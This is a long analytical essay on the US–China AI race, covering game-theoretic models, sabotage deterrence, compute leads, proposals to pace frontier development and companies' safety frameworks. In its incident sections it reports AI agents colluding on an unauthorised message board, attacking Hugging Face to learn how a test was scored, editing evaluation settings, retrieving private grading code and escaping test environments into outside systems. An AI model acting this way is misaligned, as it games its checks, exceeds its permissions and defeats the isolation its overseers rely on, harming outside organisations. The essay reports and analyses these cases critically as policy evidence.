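| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: after doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The third row supports restraint less than it seems to. Racing and restraint are worth the same if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races, so a state with those payoffs never does worse by racing. To show that restraint is better, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need a further reason, such as the extra benefits they expect from cooperation or penalties for breaking an agreement. They also leave out the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory, which would help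 their case. They consider it unrealistic that a rival would be certain to race, because each side's conduct influences the other's, and they take no position on what a state should do in that case.

Their argument about safety research is stronger. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails. Supporters of speed reply that researchers need powerful models to study, and that such models can do safety research themselves. This is a fair point about technical work, but it applies much less to passing laws or negotiating with China, which better models may not speed up much.

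Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put several of these possibilities into one model. Two states each choose to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe taken from surveys of researchers, or to pause. Depending on how costly a catastrophe would be, how far apart the states are and how much the winner gains, the model has four possible outcomes:

- Both pause, because the danger outweighs anything they could win.
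- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both prefer a joint pause but will race if they do not trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

The trust dilemma is only the third of these. The second is most likely when the states are nearly level, which is bad news for those who hope for restraint, because Chinese developers are only months behind. Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a pause currently looks limited, but they think it will grow as people worry more about losing control. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but their model also shows when a pause would fail.

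### Sabotage as a deterrent

A threat of force might restrain states that don't trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No state would try to dominate the others with AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

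If the threat worked, it would undermine premise 4 of the race argument, because a state that skipped tests to move faster would only become a more urgent target. But as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, the threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing and stop it. Precedents include cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. The German case also shows the risk of misjudging a rival, since the Allies were attacking a programme that was not seriously trying to build a bomb.

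AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is difficult to see because much of it consists of better algorithms, not physical objects like a new nuclear reactor or missile site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies a further assumption, that there is a recognisable level of progress at which rivals can still step in before anyone builds AI smarter than people. If AI went from harmless to dangerous quickly, rivals might strike too late. If they set the limit low to be safe, they might attack an ordinary commercial project.

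Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could delay AI but not stop it for good. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may no longer need huge data centres that rivals can find and attack. Better cybersecurity could also block milder forms of sabotage, leaving a rival to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing. Sabotage might even make AI more dangerous, since each side would want systems trained to fight the other. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical of the whole idea.

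Defenders reply that states are tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone approves. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so the practical task is to make sabotage less likely to start a war. Their prediction is persuasive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race without such a deterrence system could also end in a nuclear crisis. But the plan is less persuasive, because both sides would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, and states that could agree on that might also be able to agree on limits.

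### When people play the game

The states in these models are perfectly rational. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, while those ahead played more safely. A player's first choice also predicted later ones. These factors all mattered more than the player's general attitude to risk.

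This fits the models in which a longer lead allows more safety. It also suggests that early behaviour matters, because one unsafe choice tends to provoke another. But these findings come from exploratory analyses, and the participants were not running companies or governments.

Role-playing games are more realistic but harder to interpret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of results, from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two of the usual four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and decides how to use its AI researchers, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens,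 and dice help determine whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe.

Companies in the game generally raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. Spying and cheating on agreements were common, and government policy tended to arrive late. When a race split the world into national blocs, the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The games that ended well almost always involved cooperation, which worked best when players began building trust early.

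Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so there was no single winner. Each then had to pass its own safety check, and a single failure led to a bad ending. If three teams each had an 80 per cent chance of passing, all three would pass only about half the time.

These results are useful for finding problems that a planner might overlook, but they are poor evidence of what real governments would do. The designers built a race into the rules. They also arranged for companies to outpace governments that did not plan ahead, so late regulation is partly a product of the game. The data are the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

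Many of the players already worked on AI or were training to, and all five conference games were at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The players also didn't risk losing a real war or election. Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence that a losing state might attack, but it is weak evidence for that claim.

Running the games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western states could keep governing themselves. In the models, such a guarantee lowers e for the loser. If it reduced e from 0.5 to 0.1 in the worked example, the highest acceptable chance of disaster would fall from about 10 to 6 per cent, even if the rival did not respond. The guarantee would have this effect only if the winner could not ignore it, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage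 could ignore almost any agreement.

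## How far ahead the United States is and what slowing would cost

Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but there is little sign that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. American models are probably six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and the United States has roughly six to nine times as much AI compute. That lead could allow some months of extra safety work, although theft could eliminate much of the lead.

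### Whether China is racing towards AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes premise 1 of the race argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the idea of the United States and China racing for world domination started as "a fiction" and largely still is one. He reasons that a race needs at least two participants, and almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of the story is in the West. He sees the existing race to AGI as mainly between American companies. The Wire China likewise calls the idea of an escalating US-China race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative".

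The Chinese government and Chinese companies have ambitious goals for AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of AI funding over five years, or about $27 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of what five American companies expected to spend on data centres and other construction in 2025, though other Chinese banks, funds and companies are spending too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence.

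Most of this is evidence of competition in AI generally. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and firms should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but no date for AGI. A state racing to build superintelligence would probably pool its chips in one project and stop its companies from giving away their best models. Chinese developers still compete with each other, and many publish their models' weights. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed, but it might have done that simply to earn more from it.

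China's safety rules also suggest that it is not racing recklessly. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control, and that officials have announced plans for a law on the full life cycle of AI. Tencent published an 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model.

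These changes are recent and started from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Chinese officials still dismiss talk of existential threats as American fearmongering. Thorbecke nevertheless thinks their interest in safety is real, because the ruling party is obsessed with control and has little reason to let machines escape it.

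*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That is a fair reading of the evidence, though China's position could change. A hidden project is also possible, and the missile gap showed that even governments with secret intelligence can misjudge a rival's aims. But such a project would need large numbers of chips, which Chinese companies are short of, so it should leave some trace.

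If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the fastest race is between American companies, the US government can slow it without China's consent by setting rules that bind all of them. No company would then lose customers to a less careful American competitor. The remaining question is how much of its lead over China the United States would lose by slowing down.

### How many months, and how many chips

Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that American companies are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Older abilities also spread widely. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the most advanced models by a year or less.

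The length of a lead depends on what one measures. Developers often track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on figures from Anthropic, gives the same loss, 0.279, for three successive Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025. Their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5, so a comparison of losses alone would have shown no progress.

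Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's best released model in November 2026 scored 179.4 on the same index, but an unreleased one scored 186.3. Anthropic's released models had gained 9.5 points between June and November, or about 1.9 a month. At that pace, the unreleased model was between three and four months ahead. The real American lead could therefore be several months longer than the public one, unless Chinese companies have unreleased models that are just as far ahead of their released ones. Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI companies.

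Compute is easier to estimate because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the ratio at nine, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts it at six or seven. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. Rhodium compares chips installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad.

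Rhodium also estimates how the ratio might change by 2030 under two scenarios. In one, President Trump makes deals that let Chinese firms rent American compute. In the other, the United States strictly enforces its controls on chips, smuggling and remote access.

| American compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | China struggles to expand chipmaking | China expands chipmaking quickly |
|---|---|---|
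| Deals with China | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If China struggles to make its own chips, enforcing chip controls more than triples the American advantage. Someone who fears losing the race could therefore gain a great deal from these controls before giving up any safety test. Critics, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner, which would move the outcome towards the right-hand column.

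### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by Forethought in October, is the most direct attempt to estimate what the United States would lose by slowing down. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the United States would lose too much by it. He defines pacing as limiting frontier research, for example by capping the compute companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI. He thinks the loss looks acceptable, because the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, rather than the lead of a few months in research.

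The national advantage of nine to one in compute is larger than any single company's. Epoch AI estimated that the world's five best-resourced AI developers together probably had access to less than half of all AI compute, since firms such as Google and Meta also need it for cloud customers and recommendation systems. Parrack puts a leading American company's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 times. He estimates that this gives perhaps 1.9 times the research speed when the two sides' AI is equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

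A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, offers a rough check:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With equal labour, 3.5 times the compute gives 3.5^0.45, or about 1.76, times the speed, which is close to Parrack's figure. The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a cap on research compute.

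| Share of its research compute the American company keeps | Its research speed relative to the Chinese company |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.76 |
| 50% | 1.29 |
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 23% | 0.91 |

The last row corresponds to a proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an auditor would verify it, and they would then shift much of it from improving AI to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on making models more capable. Capping that share at 15 per cent would leave it with 23 per cent of its former research compute. By the formula, it would then work at 91 per cent of the Chinese company's speed and lose about one month of its lead in a year. Larsen and Dean expect such a cap, starting in January 2027, to delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI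 improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

The table overstates the leader's advantage in one respect. If American companies did research at 1.76 times the Chinese speed and nothing leaked, their lead would grow by about nine months every year. But Ding estimated in 2023 that Chinese models were years behind, and they are now months behind. Followers evidently make up for slower research, probably in large part by copying, so the formula describes only part of the race.

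A more cautious calculation assumes a steady six-month lead that already accounts for copying. Halving research compute cuts the leader's speed to 0.5^0.45, or 73 per cent, of what it was. If the follower kept its pace, six months at that speed would shorten the lead by about 1.6 months, and stopping frontier research completely for two months would shorten it by two. Either would leave a lead of at least four months.

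### Whether accidents already cost more time than caution

Parrack goes further and argues that pacing might slow development little or not at all, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. OpenAI also notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents after break-ins like the one at the Medicare portal.

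OpenAI's lost weeks are good evidence that accidents cause delays, but weaker evidence that a slower pace would have prevented them, because a company moving slowly can also make mistakes. If, to use invented numbers, a developer faced a 60 per cent chance each year of a three-month setback, and pacing cut this to 20 per cent, it would save 1.2 months a year on average. That would nearly offset the 1.6 months in the example above, but a smaller reduction in accidents would fall further short.

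OpenAI's pauses probably changed the American lead over China very little, because Anthropic and Google could carry on. An accident bad enough to make the government stop every developer at once would set the country back much more. The risk of such an accident is a better reason for pacing than the time OpenAI lost.

### Three objections to relying on compute

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument, one of which is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. He calculates that even if China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and have about seventeen times as much left as China for everything else. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left and the United States has 8.5.

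That sum treats American compute as one pool, but it is divided among companies. If the leading Chinese company holds less than 29 per cent of China's compute, a project that pooled all of China's compute would have more than the leading American company, even though that company has 3.5 times as much as its leading Chinese rival today. Pooling would take chips from firms that use them profitably, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Still, if the US government limited how fast its companies advance, it should watch for such a project and be ready to let American developers pool their own resources, at least for safety work.

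A second objection is that export controls might fail while America is slowing down. In the extreme cases of Rhodium's estimates, America's advantage could shrink from seventeen times to three times. But that would take years, because China would have to build factories or import and install chips. American companies under a cap would also still own their chips and could return them to research if the controls broke down.

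The third objection is that the United States could accidentally let China pull ahead. Parrack replies that if the two countries' AI were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker.

This is reassuring if the United States and its rivals are at parity, but less so if the United States falls behind. Nine mediocre defenders may not stop one excellent attacker, especially in hacking, where the attacker needs to find only one hole. The United States would therefore have to notice that its lead was shrinking before the lead disappeared. A cap that officials could relax when the measured gap fell below, say, three months would be safer than one with a fixed end date, but it would depend on imperfect measurements.

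### Better algorithms and the value of chips

If progress came mostly from better algorithms, a large stock of chips might protect the leader less than Parrack thinks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence for this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which mainly discusses how companies could measure progress in order to pace it. According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress had been so rapid in recent years that it accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

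China can manage training runs of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 30,000 of them could complete such a run in about three months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 100,000 chips, and a developer who had them all could complete the same run in a month.

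A Chinese company that knew everything Anthropic knows could therefore probably train a comparable model. But Chinese companies lack some of that knowledge, and finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use it to run experiments, produce artificial training data and do reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

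METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute, and after allowing for that he puts AI's share below half. If he is right, capping research compute would be an effective way to slow AI research, and the American surplus of compute is a real research advantage.

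A rival with less compute would also gain less from copying some discoveries. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help only slightly in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, an improvement saves a tenth of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. This protects the leader only against rivals that lack the compute for large runs, and leading Chinese companies probably have enough.

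Parrack's conclusion still holds given Kaplan's evidence, but it depends more on secrecy, because algorithms are much easier to steal than data centres. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by theft or distillation, and he lists time to improve security as one benefit of pacing.

### What falling costs mean for a follower

Epoch AI's cost estimates seem at first to favour whoever is behind. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04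 cents a question.

A follower who reaches the same score six months after the leader would pay

13^(−0.5) = 0.28,

or 28 per cent of what the leader paid at first. Costs fall faster than average when a score is new, at a rate of about 75-fold a year, and a follower only months behind benefits from that early drop. At that rate the follower would pay only 12 per cent.

| Months behind the leader | Share of the leader's first cost, at the average rate | Share at the initial rate |
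|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 34% |
| 6 | 28% | 12% |
| 9 | 15% | 4% |

These costs cover running a model, not training it. Part of the early drop may also be lost profit. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors arrive. One reader of their article added that investors' money may be keeping prices below the true cost.

The leader's costs also fall. Six months later, it too can offer the old level of performance for about 28 per cent of the original price, so falling costs give the follower no price advantage. For this reason, Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears. Falling costs do not reduce the nine-to-one advantage in compute either, because both sides can do more with their chips.

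But falling costs do shorten the time that a particular ability stays scarce. At 13-fold a year, costs fall by a factor of nine in about ten months. If China had a model as good as today's best, it could then run as many copies on its present chips as the United States can run now. This matters most for hacking and other dangerous uses, where the harm depends on what an attacker can do and not only on whether the defender can do more. A lead gives defenders some months to prepare, and companies that skip tests to extend it add only a few weeks.

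### How China might respond

All these calculations assume that China would keep its present pace if America slowed down, but China might slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American pacing would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is a problem for people who favour racing, because the more China's progress depends on American work, the less China gains from an American pause. The House Homeland Security Committee believes that China's progress largely does depend on it. China could use the pause to catch up, but it would then have to do original research to get ahead.

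A Chinese government that had shown little interest in a sprint might instead see an American pause as its chance, especially if it was only a few months behind. Tighter chip controls could slow it down, but Beijing might see controls and pacing together as a plan to keep China in second place for good. Salib (2026) predicts in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would refuse any agreement that would keep it there. He wants the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to win a deal that binds both sides.

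AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also says that China must show restraint in return. Rhodium attributes a stricter version of this view to Anthropic and many supporters of tough technology controls, who think the United States can safely slow down only if China does so at the same time.

They are probably right about a long slowdown, since a lead of six to nine months cannot cover a pause of several years. Chinese agreement is less important for a short one. Anthropic has said it will delay the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If every American company did the same and China carried on at full speed, a six-month lead would shrink to about four and a half months.

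The United States and China have made little progress towards a longer, joint slowdown. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control.

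## What companies and governments have done to safety in the name of the race

Since 2025 the leading AI companies have made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do, and the US government has cited the race as a reason to remove rules. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training a new model, though no federal law required them to.

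### Safety promises that depend on rivals

A frontier AI company's safety framework is a published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases such a model. The company writes the framework itself and can change it.

In its first safety framework, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

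OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax these requirements if another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. To relax the requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

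Google DeepMind has a similar clause. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless every company with equally capable models uses them, so its own use of them might depend on whether others did the same. All three companies were writing about other AI developers in general, not specifically about China.

This reasoning is sounder for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm once another capable model with weak safeguards is available. But each system that might escape its developer's control adds to the total risk, so one company's carelessness doesn't justify another company taking the same risk. If two companies each run an independent 5 per cent risk of losing control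 of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.75 per cent.

OpenAI's clause also lets the company loosen its safeguards after a rival has been careless, without requiring it to tighten them after a rival becomes more careful. A promise to pause if the other leading companies paused would depend just as much on what rivals do, but it would make an agreement easier to reach.

### The companies' defence

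In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes the fullest case for staying in the race. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He wants Anthropic to compete at the frontier and show that a careful company can succeed there, a strategy he calls a "race to the top".

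In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how one company's caution could spread. He says many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks each to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Competition could plausibly improve safety this way, since AI companies compete hard for staff, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's hiring.

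Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are still "woefully inadequate".

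Competition is most convincing as a defence when a company refuses to pause for a long time on its own, because competitors could take its customers and staff and soon have better models. It is a much weaker defence for cutting a particular two-week test. Every company can also use the same excuse, and if each keeps going because the others would, none has to show that its own safeguards are good enough. Rules that bound all the American companies would remove that excuse, at least for competition among themselves.

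### What Washington has changed

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. In July his administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement by Trump that global competitors are racing to exploit AI, and that American dominance must be "unquestioned and unchallenged".

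According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the plan calls for removing regulations, considering a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, and reviewing past actions by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. It also prioritizes evaluating models, researching how they work inside, and protecting against biological threats. The administration was therefore willing to pay for safety research while reducing companies' legal duties, and only the reduction in legal duties counts as weakened safety.

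The administration has also tried to override, or preempt, state laws on AI. In 2025 its allies in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI, with no federal rules to replace the state ones, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. That December, Trump signed an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that American companies were in a race with adversaries and needed freedom from cumbersome rules. A 2026 proposal would preempt state laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. It was still a proposal in July.

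The race is a poor reason to override these state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for federal law, notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models' abilities and risks. A company that has already tested a model loses little time by publishing a summary of the results. A better argument for preemption is that fifty different sets of rules are expensive to follow, but that argument doesn't depend on competition with China.

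The US defence department went further in its AI strategy of January 2026, telling the armed forces to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not fully match those of its users. This is premise 3 of the race argument, stated as policy without an estimate of either risk. The phrase "imperfect alignment" covers both tools that plan deliveries of spare parts and agents that can break into computer networks. The rule may be reasonable for the delivery tools, where an error does little harm and a person can correct it, but it would be dangerous for the agents.

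### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them attacked a real target, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

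According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents building on other agents' work also ran commands on the company's own research machines, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

Amodei says the agents acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess about agents that do not exist yet. The incident is better evidence for the narrower claim that hundreds of agents can cooperate on an attack that their developer did not order and had tried to make impossible.

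Other companies had similar trouble. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed an incident. An OpenAI agent had breached the Australian Medicare portal in June.

In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company also cancelled a release that year.

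### Whether competition caused the failures

Several facts suggest that competition has weakened safety. Amodei, who has seen the industry's commercial incentives from inside two of the companies, writes that they can drive a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that a New York Times investigation found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper published the investigation while OpenAI was holding an event to present new products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

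None of this shows that the executives ignored the warnings *because* of a rival. Managers also dismiss warnings because they disagree with them, want to save money or have heard too many. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of dangerous abilities, which a company careless about safety might have skipped. Keeping more than a thousand capable agents apart is also a new problem, and a laboratory with no competitors could have got it wrong.

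Several companies had such incidents, but that doesn't settle the question either. The common cause could be the competition among them, or the similar ways they build their agents and train them to score well on tests.

Dated internal records would be the best evidence of whether competition weakened the safeguards. Suppose they showed that an engineer had proposed stronger isolation for the test, estimating that it would take three weeks, and that a manager had refused. The refusal would be evidence of competitive pressure if the manager's reason was a competitor's upcoming release, but of poor judgement if the manager thought the isolation was unnecessary. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and the case may make some of these records public. The state could win without proving anything about competition, though,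 because a harm can be foreseeable whatever the company's reasons for ignoring it.

Researchers could also compare how long companies test their models just after a rival releases a better one with how long they test them at other times. Simply counting incidents would mislead researchers, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not.

OpenAI's September delay is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a company in a race cannot stop. OpenAI stopped while Anthropic and Google carried on, but only after a model had got past its safeguards, so the delay is weak evidence of how cautious a company under pressure will be before something goes wrong.

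### How the industry turned towards restraint

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, a more modest request than an immediate pause.

Amodei had already moved a long way from Anthropic's earlier position. In 2025 the company supported laws that required only transparency, because it feared that stricter ones, written before anyone understood the risks, would miss the most important dangers. By June 2026 Amodei thought those dangers were clear enough for binding rules. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with the company's proposals, compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. He proposed that outside experts test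 powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material that could be made into weapons, and would then need stricter rules.

None of this would have slowed the training of new models. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slowing that too. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what could go wrong.

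He also explained that he had not supported the pause others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared it to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the faults that researchers need to understand, and he thinks studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good explanation of what a slowdown is for, but it leaves out the time that governments would have gained in 2023 to write laws and negotiate.

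His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because coordination between competitors can be illegal.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

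The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of their companies, disagreed. Whether such calls mainly serve the companies that make them is a separate question from whether the companies act on them.

### Anthropic's delay

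On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company would use the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

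The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because the programs that detect attempted misuse were not yet good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. It had moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. According to Parekh, it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

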